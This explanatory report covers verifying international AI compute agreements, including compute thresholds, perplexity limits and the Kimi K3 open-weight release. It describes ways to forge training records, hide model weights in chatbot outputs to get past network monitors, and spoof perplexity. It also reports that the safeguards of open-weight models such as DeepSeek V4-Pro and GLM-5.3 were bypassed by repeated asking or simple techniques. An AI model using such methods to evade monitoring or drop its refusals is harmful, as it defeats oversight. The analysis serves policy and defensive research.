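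Repeating a sample of a training run's segments takes much less computation than the original run. If a run of 10^24 FLOP has 1,000 equal segments and the inspectors repeat 30 of them, they need 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or less than a day on 1,000 H100s.

A match shows that the recorded code and data lead from one checkpoint to the next. It doesn't quite prove that the developer did the training, because a cheat might construct a record that passes the test with much less computation. For instance, the "training" code could copy finished weights that the cheat had hidden in the data. A cheat could also join pieces of different runs, and a random sample would probably miss the joins, which would be the only false parts.

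Inspectors can make forgery harder by requiring random starting weights and a random data order, which prevents a developer from arranging the data to reach a chosen result. They can also run tests that need little computing power on every segment, such as checking that the weights never jump and that each checkpoint has partly memorised the data it was just trained on. Experiments support some of these defences, but Baker and colleagues describe the testing as limited and do not rule out new attacks.

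Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from them, is particularly hard to check because the model produces data during training, so nobody can shuffle that data in advance. Rounding also complicates checks, since the same program can give slightly different results when chips add numbers in a different order. Inspectors have to tolerate these small differences without letting a forgery pass.

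Inspectors also need somewhere to re-run the computations. The developer will not want foreign inspectors to see its code and weights, and the inspectors will not trust the developer's machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a mutually trusted data centre but calls it "a tall order".

### Limiting the bandwidth between chips

Inspectors could avoid reading any code by making large training runs physically impractical. When many chips train one model together, they constantly exchange *gradients*, the numbers used to adjust each weight. Chips that answer users' questions mostly need to send text.

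*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside. A rough calculation shows why the slow connections could carry a model's text output but would prevent training across groups. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and a token takes about two bytes, the group sends out around 0.5 megabytes a second. The gradients for a model with 30 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fill 60 gigabytes. Sending them once through a connection just fast enough for the text would take about 33 hours, and an ordinary training run requires many thousands of such exchanges.

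The limit needs only minor changes to existing technology, along with inspectors who can check the cables. But a group of 128 H100s could still train a model by itself. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for their 16-chip limit, it would perform 10^24 FLOP in about three months and reach the 10^23 limit on further training in nine days. Their treaty would therefore need smaller groups or additional checks by inspectors.

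Smaller groups of chips make it harder to serve large models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would leave little room for users' data. Developers might also find ways to train across slow connections by exchanging gradients less often or compressing them, so the draft treaty would restrict research on such methods.

### Recording everything that leaves the building

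Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a different use of network taps. They would put a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and record a *hash* of everything that passes through. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash alone. The procedure for outgoing data is roughly this:

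1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each message's technical header in which an operator could hide information. It also sends messages on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them can't carry a code.
2. A processor calculates hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
3. The operator stores the full data.
4. Months later, perhaps, the inspectors choose some hashes and demand the data behind them.
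5. The operator delivers the data to a secure facility, which checks that they match the hashes and that the declared job really produces them. The inspectors don't see the data themselves.

The operator has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the inspectors will choose. If it sent out the weights of a secret model and declared them as chatbot answers, re-running the chatbot would not produce the same data.

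The design's main advantage is that the two sides need not agree on a processor they both trust. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey's conclusion that no single technique can assure a buyer that a chip is free of sabotage by a highly capable adversary. In their gateway, each side supplies the devices it relies on and watches the other side's through passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without any computation. The operator can therefore see that only hashes go to the inspectors, and the inspectors can see that nobody has altered the hashes. Where the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two, so neither side can choose the result and use it to send a message.

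Inspectors would need to check only a small part of the traffic. If a fraction p of the records is false and they challenge k records at random, the probability of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1 per cent of records are false, the chance of finding at least one with 3,200 challenges is 1 − 0.999^3200, or about 96 per cent. The total amount of traffic does not affect this chance. The same formula applies to re-running segments of training. If a developer has falsified a tenth of the segments, re-running a sample of 30 gives a 96 per cent chance of detecting it.

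The probability of detection falls quickly as false records become rarer. If 0.01 per cent are false, 3,200 challenges give a 27 per cent chance of catching the operator. The false share of the records, p, can also be much smaller than the secret share of the computation, because a secret training run could use a large part of a data centre's chips for weeks and send out very little until it was finished.

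A tap at the edge of a data centre is meant to stop the results of secret work from getting out. But a training run above the cap would break the draft treaty even if its weights never left the building, and the tap might not detect it. Cankaya and colleagues say that other measures, such as compute accounting or taps between the chips, have to cover this case.

They also found a leak that their gateway doesn't close. Because re-running has to tolerate small rounding differences, an operator can hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token of a chatbot's answers. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that makes

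200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

which is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, with every chip busy and the operator in control of all the answers. At a site with 10,000 chips the leak would be a twentieth of that, and the 60 gigabytes of a 30-billion-parameter model would still get out in about three days. Making inference exactly repeatable would largely close the leak. DeepSeek has published software intended to do this without much loss of speed.

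Cankaya and colleagues do not deal with undeclared data centres, whether a declared job is legal, or how to re-run it. They assume that somebody monitors the building closely enough to rule out hidden radio transmitters and signals sent along the power lines. Their design does not limit secret messages going into the data centre.

Nobody has built the full device yet. A simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other engineers, however, have built filters of this kind that run at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

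### How far existing hardware goes

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford, is the most optimistic of the large studies. It concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some of them with existing hardware. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic and include rapid progress in algorithms and training that works well across many small data centres.

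Harack and colleagues rate the regulation of computation in data centres, which would include a cap on training runs, as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The world's existing AI chips might not need replacing, because states could use the Confidential Computing features that some chips already have, or add recording devices to the network. Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install, but they see many unanswered questions about the cost and time of doing this at scale.

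The major studies agree on a good deal, but some of them share authors. Aaron Scher worked on the draft treaty, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on the Oxford report and the study of six layers. The studies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had written them.

Developers' need for secrecy is a serious obstacle to inspection. A developer's weights, code and data are its most valuable property, and the draft treaty would make developers show all their training code and data to officials of a rival power. Both Oxford schemes try to avoid this with a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, where a program checks the secret material and releases only the result. No design for such a centre is ready, and Harack and colleagues list a roadmap towards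 one among the research still to be done.

Military computing is even harder to inspect. The draft treaty allows lighter physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites. This makes the treaty easier for governments to accept, but those sites are also an obvious place for a government to cheat.

Inspection equipment could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, openly published designs that both sides examine. The equipment would have no internet connection, and random samples would be taken apart. Foreign inspectors could have escorts, as they did in nuclear arms control.

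The register creates a different risk because it gives a rival the address of every large cluster. Scher and colleagues list easier disabling as an advantage of concentrating chips, and their draft permits cyberattacks and military strikes, as a last resort, on data centres that violate the treaty. A military might reasonably fear that a rival would use the register as a target list. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, so this fear need not prevent an agreement.

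The draft gives countries 120 days to declare and consolidate their chips, but the technology for checking what the chips do may be years away. Scher and colleagues consider two to five years the most relevant estimate for developing secure on-chip mechanisms, and fitting them to existing chips could take another one or two. MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier work says that in-person inspections could begin almost immediately. Inspectors could then count chips, install cameras and look for tampering. If they could not determine what the chips were doing, the draft would require the operator to switch them off. A shutdown is fairly easy to verify, but it would be very expensive for companies whose services run on those chips.

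Such costs make political will hard to find. Asked in May 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Better verification would help with that worry, but somebody has to pay for years of research before there is a treaty to verify. Harack and colleagues expect AI computations to remain largely unverifiable unless governments decide to build the necessary systems.

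Governments could begin with the parts of a treaty they can check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. Scher and colleagues consider a similar approach to the register of sites. Countries would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, and those with more than 10,000 within the next 30. They note that the delay would give a government more time to hide its smaller clusters.

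## What a training-compute threshold says about a model

Baker and colleagues note that even if inspectors can verify that a model took fewer than X operations to train, someone still has to work out separately whether such a rule addresses the danger. The European Union's AI Act already sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets one of 10^26. Crossing either threshold triggers duties but does not ban the model.

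### What each law requires, and who does the measuring

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act lets the Commission fine developers from August 2026.

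The presumption can be wrong, so the Act allows exceptions to the threshold in both directions. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is not among the most capable, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as its number of users.

SB 53 defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to National Law Review, the heaviest duties fall only on developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must publish an annual framework for managing risks, while smaller developers only need to publish a transparency report, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor.

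In both places, the developer measures the training compute. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the developer can calculate it from the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran, or from the formula 6 × N × D. The developer should believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. This generous margin matters only when the training compute is close to the threshold.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November 2026 California's governor announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state's Department of Technology must also recommend every year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according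 to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### Kimi K2 and its successor

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, was among the strongest open-weight models of its time. Moonshot's technical report gives 32 billion active parameters, out of about a trillion, and 15.5 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

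This is less than a third of the EU threshold, so a 30 per cent error would not put it over. But it is three times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

In January 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which it made by training the original K2 on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. The total is then

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3.05 × 10^13) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so it is also under the European threshold and well under California's. The table compares K2.5 with other models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

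| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

GPT-4 took more than three times as much computation to train as K2.5 but scored 22 points lower. Grok 4 took about 86 times as much as K2.5, if Epoch AI's speculative figure is right, but their scores are too close to tell apart. The European threshold would have covered GPT-4 but not K2.5.

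The comparison probably flatters the Kimi models somewhat. Benchmarks measure only part of what a model can do, and distillation can add capability cheaply.

California's threshold has a similar problem with much newer models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). McCandlish later clarified that this includes reinforcement learning, according to a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Most of that year's Claude models would then not be frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if even one of its models crossed the threshold, which McCandlish's statement does not rule out.

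### Algorithmic progress

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated how fast better algorithms reduce the computation that training takes, using models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 14 months. A level that takes 10^25 FLOP today would then take this much in two years:

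- 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP if the requirement halves every 14 months
- 1.3 × 10^24 if it halves every 8 months
- 3.6 × 10^23 if it halves every 5 months

Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed threshold of 10^25 would miss such a model within two years.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues dispute the idea of a single rate of progress. They tested important innovations one at a time in small models and could explain only a small part of the estimated gain. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as computation grows, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. On their account, progress for small models has been much slower than the usual estimates imply. If they are right, a developer far below a threshold gains less from each year's improvements than the list above suggests, but one just below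 it may gain as much as the list suggests.

Estimates for recent models depend on figures that developers rarely publish. Epoch AI uses the trend in capability scores and data on training compute to estimate statistically how much of the gains came from more computation and how much from better software. McCandlish's disclosure suggests a bias in this kind of analysis. If outsiders have overestimated how much computation the newest models took, they have attributed too much of the improvement to computation and too little to software.

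backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. At 40 per cent of full speed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about ten months for 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same discussion that the most dangerous capabilities may still need more. Nesov guessed that new methods in 2026 had made training about three times as efficient, which would cut a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP to 10^26, still a large run.

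### Computation outside the main training run

The formula 6 × N × D covers only *pre-training*, the main pass over the data. Much of a model's ability now comes from what developers do afterwards. The best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. This acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and with greater use of reinforcement learning.

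Reinforcement learning takes about eight operations per active parameter for each token, two to generate it and six to learn from it. A trillion such tokens would therefore add

8 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^12 ≈ 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP

to the total for Kimi K2, or about 9 per cent. The share can be much larger, and an outsider who knows only the size of the model and its pre-training data will miss all of it.

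The laws count more computation than the formula does. California's total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, as the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) explains. The AI Act's total also includes the computation used to generate *synthetic data*, which is training material written by a model.

Neither law counts inference. If a model with 32 billion active parameters writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, that takes about 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP, or roughly three seconds on an H100 running at full speed. A user can pay for more reasoning on hard problems and get better results from the same weights, without changing the training total.

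### Training across distant clusters

A developer can also spread a training run over several sites if the chips exchange data less often than after every step. *DiLoCo* (2023), by Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes one way to do this. Each cluster trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data, for 500 steps in the main experiment. The clusters then exchange the overall change in their weights, combine the changes and start the next round from the same model.

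Suppose a training step takes ten seconds and the model has 30 billion parameters, so each exchange is 60 gigabytes. Sending this over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes eight minutes. The clusters' chips would be idle 98 per cent of the time if they exchanged data after every step, and about 9 per cent of the time if they did so every 500 steps.

A second drawback of the method is that the copies drift apart between exchanges. Combining them can give a slightly worse model than ordinary training with the same computation, especially when there are many clusters. Waiting times have been tolerable in practice. Prime Intellect, an American company, trained its 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on machines on three continents. It reported that the chips were busy training 83 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent when it used only machines in the United States. These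 figures don't measure how close the chips came to full speed.

Training runs over the public internet are still small. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026 as the largest yet, has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its training used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of Kimi K2's total and a twentieth of the European threshold. Large companies can do much larger distributed runs because they own fast private links between their data centres. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centres.

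The legal thresholds apply to a training run's total computing wherever the chips are, so splitting a run across sites does not change a developer's duties. Splitting does make detection harder, because the largest single site no longer limits the size of a run. A monitor has to add up the computing at all the sites one developer uses. Ownership records and rental contracts are more useful for this than satellite images.

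### Thresholds as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute is a good way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but a poor way to decide what precautions a model needs. A developer can easily estimate the total before training starts, when the model can't yet be tested. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP also spares small developers and applies only to those who can afford some safety testing. Training at that scale takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 per cent of full speed, which costs $14 million at $2 an hour.

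False alarms are acceptable in a first filter, because they only put large but harmless models through some unnecessary tests. Missed models are a bigger problem. To catch Kimi K2 automatically, the European Union would have to lower its threshold to 3 × 10^24 FLOP or less, which would also bring in many weaker models. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but someone has to notice them by other means first.

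Sara Hooker, an AI researcher then at the company Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that thresholds as governments had written them were likely to fail. Smaller models kept outperforming larger ones from a year or two before, and techniques applied after training could make a model much more capable with little extra compute. If governments do use thresholds, Hooker wants them to adjust the thresholds as new models are released and combine them with other measures of risk.

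The Kimi models bear out Hooker's prediction about fixed thresholds, but the proposed remedies also have problems. A moving threshold, which California's annual review partly provides, requires regulators to know how much computation the leading models took, and they mostly learn this from the developers. Tests for dangerous abilities and other measures of risk are more informative than a FLOP count, but they come after training, so they can't replace a filter that works in advance.

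### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting a property of the model itself. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Its logarithm is the model's average *loss*:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the actual second token, and so on for n tokens. A lower log-perplexity is better, and a value of 0.69 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

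Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central proposal, which is that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

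Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and those limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Moving past each limit would require proof of adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

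Perplexity has an advantage over a FLOP count because it reflects better algorithms and data as well as more computation. This matters more now than it did a few years ago. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

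Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to Faisal, Kaplan argues that loss misses the large gains from reinforcement learning, and that a limit on it could push developers to pre-train smaller models and then train them more heavily, and potentially less safely, afterwards.

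Kaplan's evidence for the first point is strong, and part of it comes from OpenAI's own figures. Faisal gives the scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o because of what OpenAI did after pre-training. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees the same pattern over a longer period, with little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

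In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted their ECI scores from their perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent (interval 35 to 75) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. A limit on perplexity would then at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models, or once a limit is in force and developers put more effort into improvements it doesn't restrict.

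Comparing developers is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Two models could predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 117. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.65, and only the second appears to have passed Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion, and Ivanov made a similar correction. The choice of test text would still matter, and Kaplan compares only the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights.

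Developers could also try to make a model's perplexity worse than its abilities would suggest. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to something that does occur, but it could still be extremely capable. A developer would need a subtler method to fool an inspector, and nobody has shown how well inspectors could detect one.

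A perplexity limit would also need a different kind of inspection. Running a million tokens through a model the size of Kimi K2 takes about a minute on one H100, so the test itself needs almost no compute. But the inspector needs things that observing a data centre from outside can't provide: access to the model before reinforcement learning, test text that the developer hasn't trained on, and some assurance that this is the model the developer actually built.

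Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements, according to Faisal: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. These measurements cover the gains that perplexity misses, but they give up the main advantage of a FLOP threshold, that a developer can tell before training whether a model will cross it.

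## Kimi K3: what publishing a model's weights does to chip controls

Kaplan's auditors would work inside companies that keep their models on their own servers. If an audit went badly, such a company could delay a model, restrict access to it or withdraw it. A company can't do this once it has published the model's weights. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model, and promised the weights by 27 July. The White House alleged that Moonshot had used chips it was not allowed to have. If that is true, publishing the weights gave everyone in the world a model built with chips that export controls should have kept from Moonshot.

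### The chips allegedly behind K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. The company said in its announcement, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, that K3 still trailed two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but consistently beat the other models the company had tested.

Less than a week later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 is a Blackwell chip, so American rules bar its sale to Chinese firms. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment. Stan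 (2026), in *White House*, reports that Jensen Huang favoured embracing Chinese AI over banning it. Moonshot reportedly got round China's own import controls too, according to Ferreira (2026) in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

An official's social media post is weak evidence, even if good intelligence lies behind it, because outsiders can't check it. Bloomberg reported that documents that surfaced in November showed Moonshot renting 32 servers with Nvidia's banned B300 chips inside China, but Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

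Could 32 servers have trained K3? The answer depends on the amount of training data, which NVIDIA's *Kimi K3*, the chipmaker's own listing for the model, gives as undisclosed. If Moonshot used as much as it did for K2, or as much as for K2.5, the formula gives

6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (3.05 × 10^13) ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP

The first figure is just under the European Union's threshold and the second is well over it. A server of this type normally has eight chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed, the 256 chips would need 14 months to reach the first figure and more than two years to reach the second. The documents, if genuine, are evidence of banned chips in China, but the servers they describe can hardly have done the main training run alone. The servers would be more useful for later training or for serving users.

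To finish the run in 90 days, Moonshot would have needed about 1,200 to 2,400 Blackwell chips. Even the larger number equals 6,000 H100-equivalents, about 1 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China. To prevent a model like K3, a control would have had to stop nearly all smuggling, as well as rentals abroad.

### What independent testers found

Testers could evaluate K3 before its weights were published because Moonshot already offered access to it online. The main public assessment is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the American standards agency NIST.

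One of its tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 recent vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in this field a month earlier. In the worst such attacks, the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. K3 did not achieve this with any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the strongest models did with 20 on average.

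In the other test, models attacked a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, badly protected systems.

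UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions have these safeguards on, so ordinary users would get less help than the scores suggest. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, so its scores are closer to what any user can get.

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, according to Anzen Research, which audited the model's safety.

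### How to measure a capability lag

The *capability lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the simplest method. It counts the days from when a public closed model first scored at least as high as the open model on a single common index to when the open model's weights came out. By this measure, K3's lag is 95 days, counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April.

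In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) of Epoch AI found that the best open models since January 2026 lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points, on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. Lags for single models are much less certain. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, which suggests a lag of at least five months. But Epoch AI's interval for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159. K2.6 would be no better than GPT-5, from August 2025, at the bottom of that range, and would match a model OpenAI released three days after K2.6 at the top.

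Cyberattack ability has to be measured separately. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated networks. It then compared each open-weight model's release date with that of the closed model whose results were most similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the networks. AISI trusts the second figure less because it has fewer simulated networks than tasks. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for models from most of 2025. In December, AISI found that Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

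Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* instead combines many cyber benchmarks into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162). They warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Level of closed models in | Lag |
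|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | April 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | September 2026 | 64 days |
| Edwards and Emberson | General | Average since January 2026 | Various | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | December 2025 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | November 2025 to February 2026 | 4–7 months |
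| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | March to April 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | June 2026 | about 5 months |

Some of the disagreement arises because the sources measure the lag up to different dates. AISI counts from one release to the other, while Epoch AI's six to seven months run up to October, when it made the comparison. GLM-5.3's weights were due at the end of August, and counting up to then gives about four to six months, in line with AISI. Raschka gives both figures for K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag at release shows how soon a capability became available to everyone, and the later figure shows how far the best open model has since fallen behind.

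### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these measurements start when a closed model becomes public, although its developer had it earlier. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, for example, and released it in April 2025. An open model that matched o3 would have seemed almost four months closer to OpenAI than it was. Open developers have private models too, so the distance between two developers is

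measured lag + time the closed model stayed private − time the open model stayed private

This comes to between seven and eight months, given a measured lag of four months, a private period like o3's, and the 11 days between K3's announcement and the release of its weights. Both private periods are minimums, because a developer has a working model before announcing it.

The longer figure is the right one for judging how far ahead the leading laboratories are. The measured lag is more relevant to a hospital worried about hackers, because hackers could not use o3 before its release.

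### What release changes

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw the model. AISI explains that the developer also can no longer watch for misuse, ban users or repair weak safeguards. Anyone can copy the weights, share them and run them on a private computer, where the developer has no log of what the user asked.

Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but a user who has the weights can often easily train it to stop refusing. Some users don't need to retrain the model, because repeating the request can be enough. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but complied after the testers asked a few more times.

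The Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This seems not to have helped much. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so its comparison deserves some caution.

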